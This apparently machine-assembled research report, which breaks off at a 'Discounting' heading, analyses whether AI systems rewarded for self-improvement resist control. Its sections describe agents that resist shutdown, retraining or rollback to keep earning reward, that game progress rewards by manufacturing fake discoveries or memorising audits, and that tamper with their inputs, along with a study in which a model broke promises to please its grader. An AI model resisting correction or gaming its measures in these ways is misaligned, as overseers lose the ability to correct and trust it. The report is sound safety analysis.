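# Controllability of AI systems whose objectives reward self-improvement or growth

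## What it means to reward improvement, and what control requires

Controllability, in AI safety, is the practical ability of authorised people to stop, correct, retrain or roll back an AI system. Developers train, select or instruct some AI systems to keep improving, whether by learning more, scoring higher, gaining resources or speeding up their own development. Whether these systems are harder to control than others is an open question. They might be, because stopping can conflict with an instruction to keep improving. For example, a system told to "reach 90% on this test" has met its goal when it scores 91%, so it can stop without losing anything. If it were told to "keep raising your score", stopping at 91% would mean giving up further gains.

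A goal of scoring 90% on a test gives the system a clear stopping point only if it can be sure it scored 90%. An agent whose only goal is that score, and who is 99% certain of having reached it, could still gain a little by checking again. If the system is instead told to keep raising its score on a test marked out of 100, someone has to keep supplying harder tests for it to continue improving. Knowledge, money and computing power have no comparable limit within reach.

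An *improvement objective* is an objective that pays for increases in capability, knowledge, score or resources, with no point at which the task ends.

### Four ways to pay for a quantity

C(t) denotes the quantity at time t, which might be a test score, a stock of knowledge or a computing budget. An objective can use C in several ways, which reward different behaviour. The last column of the table shows the reward a system would receive in each of three successive periods if its score started at 50 and was then 60, 66 and 66.

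| Objective | Payment at time t | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Level | C(t) | 60, 66, 66 |
| Improvement | C(t) − C(t−1) | 10, 6, 0 |
| Growth-rate | [C(t) − C(t−1)] / C(t−1) | 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Acceleration | [C(t) − C(t−1)] − [C(t−1) − C(t−2)] | no value yet, −4, −6 |

A *level objective* rewards a system in every period for how high the quantity is, whether or not it is rising. The system stuck at 66 still receives a reward of 66 per period under this objective, but receives nothing under the improvement objective. Growth-rate objectives are more demanding, because the same ten-point gain counts for less from a higher starting point. A steady 10% per period means doubling C roughly every seven periods. An acceleration objective gives no reward even for steady gains, since each gain has to exceed the one before. Saying that a system "is rewarded for capability" could mean any of these, and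 the difference matters for control because a level objective gives a system a reason to stay switched on long after progress has stopped.

A reward for improvement must also specify how to treat losses. *Signed progress* is a reward equal to the change in a measured score, so losses give negative reward. *Clipped progress* rewards gains and ignores losses. If the score falls from 66 to 60 and then recovers, signed progress gives −6 and then +6, for a total of zero, while clipped progress gives a total of +6. A system trained on clipped progress can therefore gain reward by forgetting and relearning.

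Rewarding improvement means rewarding a measurement of it, and a system may be able to raise that measurement without getting better at what it is meant to measure. One precaution is a *sealed audit*, a fixed test that the system cannot choose, alter or train on.

### Where the objective sits

The formula doesn't specify who or what is pursuing the improvement. Improvement may be the agent's own goal, meaning that the agent chooses actions because it expects them to raise C. The agent may pursue improvement for its own sake, which makes it a *final goal*, or because it helps achieve a final goal, which makes it an *instrumental goal*. A system whose final goal is to cure a disease may study chemistry instrumentally, and would have no reason to continue once learning more chemistry stopped helping.

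The improvement may instead be the training reward, a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the system. Or it may be the basis of a selection rule, under which an outside program generates variants of a system, tests them and keeps the best. This works even if no variant represents the score. The rule can still favour bad behaviour, because a variant that scores well by tampering with the test will survive unless something catches it. An *acceptance gate*, an automated check that accepts or rejects a proposed upgrade, is one place to catch it.

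Finally, the objective may be an instruction in a prompt or a target that a company sets for itself. A company target influences people as much as software, and those people may include the ones with the authority to stop the work.

These differences affect what it takes to stop a system. An operator can withdraw an instruction immediately. Ending a selection program's loop halts it, but the variants it has already produced remain. Removing a training reward does not undo what the system has already learned from it. When an operator shuts down one agent at a company with a growth target, a colleague may start another the same day.

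Wherever the objective is located, it can drive *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which an AI system improves the system or procedure that makes the next improvement. For example, a chess program would be doing this if it rewrote its own training code, but not if it only got stronger with practice. A *successor* is the changed or new system that a round of self-improvement produces.

### Why a reward is not yet a goal

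An agent's training reward is not a reliable guide to its goal. A system rewarded for higher scores does not necessarily want higher scores, because of how reinforcement learning works. ("Want" here means only that a system steers its choices towards something across different situations.) The system attempts a task, a grader turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that whatever computation preceded a high number becomes more likely next time. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a reward for picking up trash. Training strengthens the routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away, and none of those routines has to refer to the reward. Turner concludes that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

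Training can also instil a goal that neither the reward nor the designers specified. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A system trained on an improvement reward might likewise come to value some habit that accompanied improvement in training, without valuing improvement at all.

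Language models complicate Turner's picture, since a model that understands its own situation can work out that a grader exists and aim directly for its approval. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' intentions. To make the two conflict, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

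A late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from the training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run across 14 coding evaluations that used neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

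This is fairly good evidence that more reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because the checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and the tests covered a narrow range of tasks. As a side effect, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking on the early checkpoint well below its original rate, which Højmark and colleagues suspect happened because the documents made honesty more salient. The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Seeking approval also differs from seeking improvement, since a model that wants a high score now may have no interest in a higher one later.

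Designers can confuse means with ends before training starts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Designers may well make this mistake with improvement. Most people value a higher benchmark score only because it is supposed to predict useful work. A reward function that rewards the score treats the means as the end, and if the system does acquire the rewarded goal, that goal may not include the useful work.

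### Controllability, corrigibility and the shutdown problem

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, treats controllability as a matter of degree, from no external control to direct control. Ideally, an outside controller can take over within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and organisations can test whether the controls work. The specification has separate requirements for systems that learn continuously, which makes sense because someone who understood last month's version may not understand this month's. It allows the controller to be "a human or another external agent". That is too loose for improving systems, because an AI supervised only by another AI would count as controlled even if no person could stop either of them. This report therefore requires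 control by authorised people and judges it by what they can do in practice, so an off switch that reaches only half the running copies is not enough.

*Corrigibility* is a property of the system itself, its disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
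- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

The condition about self-modification matters most for improving systems, because it requires any successor that a corrigible system creates to be corrigible too. *Human Control* (2023) more briefly defines a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

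A system can be controllable without being corrigible, or the reverse. A hostile system in a locked room with one power cable may be entirely controllable, while a cooperative system running on thousands of machines that nobody has listed may be corrigible but practically impossible to recall. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a sufficiently capable one might find a way round its limits. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of how law could govern AI agents, relies more on such limits. It takes the theoretical results to show that nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, and recommends permissions and external layers that work without the agent's cooperation. The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues established only the weaker claim that no proposal had yet met all of its conditions. The recommendation seems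 sound whether or not the stronger claim is true, at least for systems that the external layers can still contain.

This worry predates the terms now used to describe it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), expected such a machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

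The *shutdown problem* is a narrow version of corrigibility that concerns only a shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. If the agents didn't have to be competent, the problem would be trivial, because a program that does nothing is easy to switch off. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI models on shutdown requests, also defines the problem in terms of useful agents. If the designers make shutdown worth too little to the agent, it has a reason to protect itself from the button, but if they make it worth too much, Soares and colleagues warn, the agent may deliberately do harm so that alarmed programmers press it. The ban on causing a press addresses this second danger. Thorstad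 (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban because people may well want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### What the convergence argument already predicts

The main theoretical reason to expect resistance is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival, resources and self-improvement. Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its standard statement in 2012. Arbital's reference page *Averting instrumental pressures* argues that an agent gets more of what it wants if nobody shuts it down, whether it wants paperclips, diamonds or human flourishing. The page lists several other pressures, including one to self-improve "at the fastest possible rate". The argument therefore predicts self-improvement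 even in systems that nobody asked to improve, so an observer cannot tell from self-improvement alone whether it is an agent's final goal or a means to another goal.

Thorstad objects that the argument draws a conclusion about a whole agent from only one of its goals. An agent may have several final goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. Even if survival helps with one goal, the agent may not choose it after weighing them all. The objection is a good one, and it means that the convergence argument identifies a pressure toward self-preservation but doesn't establish how strong it is. The objection is weakest for an agent whose only final goal is improvement, because that agent has no other final goal to weigh against survival.

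The convergence argument already predicts pressure against shutdown for other final goals. Whether making improvement the final goal adds to that pressure depends largely on which goal it is compared with. Compared with "reach 90% on this test", it very probably does, because the work of improving never ends. The answer is much less clear for "make as many paperclips as possible", since a system with that goal never finishes either and already has reason to become more capable.

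The two agents may differ in how corrections short of shutdown affect them. The paperclip maker loses reward from a rollback only if the older version makes fewer paperclips, whereas an agent rewarded for signed progress loses reward from the rollback itself, because C falls. (Under clipped progress the fall carries no penalty, and the agent can be rewarded again for the same improvement.) But an agent rewarded only for improving may have little to lose from being switched off once it has stopped improving for good, while the paperclip maker at the same plateau still has paperclips to make.

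## Agents rewarded for gaining knowledge

Two designs for knowledge-seeking agents are specified in enough mathematical detail to predict how each agent would behave. Jürgen Schmidhuber's agent earns reward whenever it gets better at compressing its observations, while Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's earns reward for ruling out false theories of its world. Both designs assume that the agent pursues what its formula rewards. A trained system may not adopt its training reward as a goal, so the results apply to it only to the extent that it does.

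### Compression progress

Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which a computer can rebuild it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of falling apples. A record of many falls takes up a lot of memory, but a short program for Newton's law of gravity can predict most of it, leaving much less to store. Any predictor can compress data this way, because someone who has the predictor needs to record only its errors. The number of bits an agent needs to store its history therefore measures how much regularity it has found.

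Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h, so that lower is better. Schmidhuber's reward at time t+1 is

C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h),

where h is everything the agent has observed up to time t+1. If the old compressor needs 1,000 bits for that history and the new one needs 900, the agent earns 100. Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise an agent could seem to get worse merely because it had seen more.

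Schmidhuber's objective rewards an agent for improvements in compression, because rewarding the level of compression would favour dull surroundings. An agent sitting in the dark receives inputs that never change, so it can compress them almost completely. If the reward depended on the level of compression, the agent would be rewarded at every step for staying there. Under Schmidhuber's objective, the reward stops once the agent has learned that the room is dark. He calls data "beautiful" to an observer who can describe it briefly, and "interesting" while that description is still getting shorter.

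Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors. This works only if a predictor with large errors goes on to improve, as he had assumed it would. No predictor can learn white noise, so its errors stay high and the agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching a screen of it, a failure now known as the noisy-TV problem. The 1991 version rewarded improvements in the predictor instead, so agents earned nothing for watching noise because the errors never fell.

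Schmidhuber openly presents curiosity as a means to solving problems that someone else has set, which he writes is the real goal of many systems. He proposes building curiosity in because an agent with limited computing power would waste time discovering its value. He assumes that explaining the past better can only help, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Building in curiosity this way is the step that Marklund and colleagues warn about, where designers reward a means as though it were the end. His formula also adds up reward over the agent's remaining life, and he notes that the agent can take account of chances to extend that life, so the original design already contains an instrumental reason to survive.

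*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Moshe Looks, 2010) raises two objections to rewarding compression progress. The more serious one, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk, is that an agent can manufacture worthless discoveries. It starts with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a seed of n random bits into a random-looking sequence, in this case of 2ⁿ bits. Without the seed, the agent sees no pattern and stores the sequence in full. It then looks up the seed and can compress the whole sequence to n bits plus the generator's code. With a 20-bit seed, about a million bits shrink to 20 plus that code. The agent can make the reward as large as it likes by using a longer seed, without learning anything most people would care about.

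An agent with unlimited computing time would gain almost nothing from this, because it could have found the seed by trying every possible one. But Schmidhuber meant his reward for agents with limited computing power. They can exploit it because his formula rewards an agent when a better compressor shortens its history, with no penalty when new data lengthens it. An agent can add a million random-looking bits without losing any reward, then earn a million bits of reward for removing them.

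Looks suggests weighting the data so that an agent gets no reward for compressing a pseudorandom sequence but some reward for compressing books or images of faces. This would probably work for the cases that designers think of, but it requires someone to specify in advance what is worth knowing, and the original principle was appealing because it didn't require that. His second objection concerns compression progress as a theory of human taste. People discount a reward t steps away by roughly 1/(1+t), so their preferences shift as the reward gets closer, and they may choose a quick, small insight over the sequence of observations that would teach them most. This matters less for machines, because designers can build them to discount differently.

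The idea is still in use. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes self-improvement as a cycle in which a system learns from data and then generates new data or problems to learn from. It argues that past progress helps to predict future progress, and that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent that follows this rule would stop studying subjects in which it no longer makes progress. But the cycle also gives the system control over its own data, and Rayhawk's example relies on that control.

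### Scoring progress on a fixed test

One way to close this loophole is to keep the data fixed. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) reward an agent with signed progress on a sealed audit. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim at it.) Let E(θ) be the prediction loss of model θ on the audit, so lower is again better. The reward at step t is E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ).

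Suppose the loss goes from 5 to 4, back up to 4.5 and then down to 3. The rewards are +1, −0.5 and +1.5, which add up to 2, exactly the difference between the first loss and the last. This always happens, because each intermediate loss enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

total reward = E(start) − E(end).

Because this sum telescopes, the total reward equals the real improvement on the audit, whatever route the agent took. If no model can get the loss below some minimum, the total reward can't exceed E(start) minus that minimum. For a part of the audit that is pure noise, the minimum is the noise's entropy, the average uncertainty that no predictor can remove, so a noisy TV can produce only a limited reward. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of these proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

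The ceiling matters for control because less and less reward remains as the model approaches the minimum. (The cancellation is exact only if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. Discounting changes the sum and, with it, the agent's attitude to being stopped.)

A real audit has a finite number of questions, so its score is only an estimate. Let Δ be the largest gap between the estimated and true loss for any model that the agent could become. At worst, the audit overstates the starting loss by Δ and understates the final loss by Δ, and so

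measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

Only the two endpoints enter the calculation, which is why the error does not build up over a long run. If the agent can become any of N models, losses lie between 0 and R, and the audit has n randomly drawn questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 possible models, 512 questions, a maximum loss of 4.6 and 95% confidence, Δ could be as high as 0.47. The allowance of 2Δ is then 0.94, a sizeable part of the whole scale, and halving it takes four times as many questions. The formula gives a worst case, and Mittal and Gupta call its constant loose. The deviation they measured shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5. The number of possible models, N, is a bigger worry, because a large neural network can become vastly more than 1,000 different models. If it can memorise the audit, the bound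 is no longer useful.

### How progress rewards go wrong

The identity holds only if lost knowledge counts against gains. To see what happens when progress is clipped instead, suppose a model alternates between remembering something and forgetting it, and its loss is 2 when it remembers and 3 when it has forgotten.

| Step | Model | Loss | Signed reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | has forgotten | 3 | – | – |
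| 1 | relearns | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | forgets | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | relearns | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | forgets | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | +2 |

After 1,000 steps the model is back where it began, and clipped progress has paid it 500.

Mittal and Gupta tested this and other failures using software that generates grid puzzles, where the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Their main set-up had 24 families of learnable puzzles, 8 of pure noise, and 5,000 training steps. They repeated most experiments with 20 random seeds, or starting points, and a full-scale attack on the audit with 12. In the clipping test, the model ended slightly worse than it started, by an average of 0.07. The signed measure of progress reflected that loss, but the clipped measure still gave a reward of 1.42.

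Letting the agent choose the data on which it is scored did far more damage. Measured progress was between 29 and 30 on the data the agent chose but only between 0.72 and 0.74 on the sealed audit, so the agent's data overstated true progress about 40 times. When the choice of data was most biased, performance on the audit fell slightly. An agent that controls its own test can keep picking questions on which its loss is falling. Because the test keeps changing, the rewards don't cancel to leave the difference between a fixed starting score and a fixed finishing score.

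The audit can also fail if its questions do not stay secret. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on an audit of 24 questions. Its apparent progress was +2.39, but its true progress, measured on fresh questions, was −1.50. The model had memorised the answers while getting worse at the task.

Hiding the questions did not always help, because the scores also reveal information. In another test, an attacking program saw only its scores on a 200-question audit but could request 8,000 of them. It pushed measured progress 3.24 above true progress, past the allowance of 1.64, in all 20 runs. Drawing a fresh subset of questions for each score reduced the gap to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing one only when it clearly beat the previous best, or releasing just one score reduced the gap to zero. The attack's success rate also fell to zero when the audit had 3,200 questions or more. The test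 was deliberately easy to attack, and the full-scale version of the attack stayed within the allowance.

These experiments support the theory well, since each dropped assumption produced the predicted failure. They are weaker evidence that signed progress is a good guide to what to learn. The model spent 21.9% of its training on noise when practice puzzles were selected using signed progress, compared with 50.4% when they were selected using a reward based on prediction error. But random selection led to only 25% on noise, and the final accuracies were close, at 0.387 for signed progress and 0.376 for random selection.

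Mittal and Gupta describe their result as "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee". A dangerous system that truly improves will score well on an accurate audit. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot alter the audit, and ensuring this for a capable agent is already a control problem.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that can alter everything they observe. All four are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every world that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if nothing limited its reasoning.

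| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward signal it receives | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | Shows itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
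| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out, weighted by plausibility | Avoids constant use |

The *delusion box* represents any way an agent can change its inputs before they reach it, such as rewiring its own sensors. At each step, the agent writes a short program that the box applies to all input from the outside world. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

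The reward-maximising agent has the simplest choice, because rewards range from 0 to 1 and it can have the box report a 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of r without the box will start using it by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). For an agent expecting 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a prior weight, and each observation rules out the worlds that predicted something else. Its utility is the negative of the total weight of the remaining worlds, measured at a fixed distance in the future. If it starts with four equally likely worlds and an observation rules out two, the remaining weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and its utility rises. The agent has no use for a box that lets it write its own inputs, because it would learn nothing from them and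 they would block its view of the outside world, where most of what it doesn't know lies. It also gains nothing by forgetting what it has learned and learning it again, since evidence never restores a world it has ruled out.

Orseau (2011) developed this agent further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, he said that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

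The claim is convincing for the agent he had in mind, whose reasoning has no limits, but Rayhawk's example makes it doubtful for real agents. The idealised agent would learn at most the n bits of the seed, but an agent that cannot search all the seeds may count the whole sequence as new knowledge. A knowledge-seeking agent on an ordinary computer might therefore be able to fake knowledge, depending on how it measured what it had learned.

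### Agents that others can rewrite

An agent that can keep its reward at the maximum seems harmless as long as nothing threatens that reward. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside its world, where the environment can read and change it. They call the agent mortal because a change to its code may leave it unable to pursue its utility. They do not discuss operators, but retraining the agent would be this kind of threat, just as deleting it would.

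For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a *survival agent*, which receives 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. The reward-maximising agent behaves the same way. Once it controls the box, it receives the maximum reward at every step, so no outside event can raise its reward, but a change to its code can lower it. They consider a simple case in which the only other possible program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility, so it has in effect acquired a level objective that rewards keeping its code unchanged.

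The reward-seeking agent can still watch the outside world for threats while using the box, because the box needs to change only its reward and can leave the rest of its input alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations entirely, so they cannot watch for threats while using the box. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

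Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. The equivalence with the survival agent covers only their special case, though they expect it to hold more widely for agents that can control their own inputs. It would apply much less to systems like those Turner describes, which training has shaped through reward without making reward their goal.

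The knowledge seeker needs its code intact to keep choosing informative actions, but it does not become a survival agent, because it is rewarded only for finding something new. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge seeker behaves as its designers intended and may be the best basis for a general AI.

The paper uses "as intended" to mean that the knowledge seeker goes on investigating the real world, which does not include letting people switch it off. According to the paper, the agent "also tries to survive" so that it can learn more, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. It would therefore have the usual instrumental reason to resist an operator who wanted to stop it while it still had much to learn. It would have as much reason to resist being retrained to want something else.

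A knowledge-seeking agent might risk its existence for a sufficiently informative experiment. A deluded reward maximiser loses the maximum reward for every step it misses, and it values nothing else that could outweigh that loss. But the knowledge seeker has more reason to act on the world, since experiments need instruments, materials and access, while the reward maximiser needs only to be left alone. Neither agent's goal gives any weight to the people its actions might harm. I would not assume from these differences that the knowledge seeker is easier to control.

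### Noise, traps and the need for options

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent had a defect already seen in Schmidhuber's agents. Orseau told MIRI that the agent worked only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same results. In a world with randomness, it could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he accepted could be called self-delusion. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) traces the problem to what the agent maximises. An entropy-seeking agent looks for inputs it considers improbable, which noise supplies endlessly. An information-seeking agent avoids this problem because it looks for inputs that will change its beliefs about which world it is in, and noise does not change them.

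*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows both behaviours in a small grid world with a source of random signals next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and stayed to observe the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version. The paper proves that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap where every action has the same result, the agent has nothing left to learn. Permanent shutdown would be much the same for an agent that understood it, so the change that stops the agent from watching noise also gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. The theorem covers traps in general and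 does not model a shutdown button, but the inference seems fairly safe for an agent that expects to learn more by continuing to run.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi, 2025) extends the connection between curiosity and power to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. The paper reinterprets one term in the agent's mathematics as *empowerment*, a drive to keep as much influence over the future as possible. On this reading, the agent seeks power partly to secure later reward and partly because states with many options open reduce its uncertainty. If so, removing the external reward would leave some of the power-seeking in place. However, the argument depends on how one reads a term in an idealised model, and it does not show how strong the drive would be in a system that someone could build.

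### Exploration that destroys the explorer

An agent that wants to keep learning has a reason to survive, but learning can also endanger it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their theorem concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. Such an agent is guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it is in by then, in any world that a computer could simulate, including worlds governed by chance. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can satisfy it by doing as well as it can inside the pit. The theorem also assumes that the real world does not offer close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could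 reasonably stop exploring.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it has tried some sequence ten times and never intends to try it again. There is a simulable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the eleventh attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every simulable world must do well in that one too, so it must eventually make the eleventh attempt. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If a sequence remains available and has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

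The agent avoids this only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose all means of self-destruction without losing many other abilities too.

Most reinforcement learning research avoids the problem of permanent mistakes by assuming that an agent can always return to an earlier state. Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically when the assumption is false.

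The theorem is about agents that seek reward, but it is relevant to knowledge seekers because two of the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore as knowledge seekers do, by choosing actions that they expect to change their beliefs. The theorem does not contradict the proof that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because an agent can avoid the traps it recognises and still enter one that it could have discovered only by trying it.

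The theorem holds for any event, not only the agent's destruction, so a dangerously curious agent cannot be expected to remove itself. The event could also be the agent disabling its off switch or causing a disaster for everyone else. In each case, the agent will either bring the event about or permanently lose the ability to do so. The theorem does not establish which event comes first or how long any of them would take. It also applies only to an agent that treats every simulable world as possible, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. An agent with firmer beliefs can explore less than the theorem requires.

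AIXI itself may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but may start giving 1 at some unknown time, or never. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward has dropped to about 1 in 103, which is too low to justify further attempts. The agent then keeps choosing the first action and may never find out that it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the danger.

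A proposed alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to choose an action when it expects to learn more from the result. When it doesn't ask, it acts on what it already knows. Mentee provably performs at least as well as the mentor eventually, and in a simple test with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

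Mentee is the only design here that gives people a say in how the agent learns. The protection is only as good as the mentor's judgement about what not to try. It also fades as Mentee learns, because the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that Mentee will still accept correction once it rarely defers.

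## When an agent paid for progress would accept shutdown

A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid shutdown as long as it expects to learn more. That reason may no longer apply once it expects to learn nothing more or to get worse. The convergence argument doesn't distinguish between these cases. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) restates the argument as the claim that a disabled system makes no further progress toward almost any objective. But an agent whose reward depends on changes in its score may expect to earn nothing, or to lose reward, by continuing to run.

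### Growth, plateau and decline

The following example is the author's own and uses invented numbers. An agent's capability C follows one of three paths over three points in time: growing (100, 110, 121), level (121, 121, 121) or declining (121, 115, 110). An operator can shut the agent down at the first point, which ends all reward, so shutdown is worth 0. The agent cannot change its path, does not discount later rewards and cares only about reward. The table shows its total future reward if it keeps running.

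| Objective | Growth | Plateau | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 231 | 242 | 225 |
| Signed progress | +21 | 0 | −11 |
| Clipped progress | +21 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | +1 | −11 | −5 |

The acceleration figures also depend on the gain just before the first point, which was 10 on the growth path, 11 on the plateau and 0 on the decline.

A positive total gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, a total of 0 leaves it indifferent, and a negative total makes it prefer to stop. The level agent therefore resists on all three paths, and its total is largest on the plateau, where it no longer improves. The signed-progress agent resists while it is growing, is indifferent on the plateau, and prefers to stop when it is declining. A growth-rate objective gives the same pattern here (+20%, 0 and about −9%). The clipped-progress agent never prefers to stop, because losses don't reduce its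 total.

The acceleration agent resists shutdown only on the growth path, where continuing is worth just 1. It most prefers shutdown on the plateau, because its gains are about to drop from 11 to 0 and the drop counts against it. If its last gain had been 0, continuing on the same plateau would be worth 0.

The signs matter more than the sizes. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten would not change any of its choices, so 231 against 21 doesn't mean that the level agent would resist eleven times as hard. Even a small extra reward for finishing its current task would end the plateau agent's indifference and give it a reason to resist.

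### What the scorer does with a stopped agent

These results assume that a stopped agent receives no more scores. A designer might instead assume that a switched-off system has no capability. Shutdown would then reduce C to zero, and signed progress would penalize the agent for the entire drop.

| Signed progress | Growth | Plateau | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | +21 | 0 | −11 |
| Shut down, scored as a fall to zero | −100 | −121 | −121 |
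| Advantage of running | 121 | 121 | 110 |

On all three paths, the agent now prefers to keep running. Its advantage from running equals its final level, because the starting score appears in both totals and cancels out.

How to score a stopped agent is therefore a design choice, which developers can easily make by accident. If software recorded a missing test result as zero, an agent that would otherwise accept shutdown when its progress plateaued would always resist it.

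The second table leaves out the agent's eventual shutdown. Suppose every run ends at some point and the reward includes the fall to zero when it does. The growing agent then earns +21 and later −121, for a total of −100, the same as if it had stopped at once. The total is also −100 on the other two paths, so an agent that does not discount is indifferent to when it is shut down. An agent that discounts at all prefers a later shutdown, because a later loss counts for less.

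A signed-progress agent also counts a rollback as a loss. If shutdown is worth 0, an agent on a plateau would therefore rather be turned off than restored to an older version, unless it expects to regain the lost progress.

### Discounting

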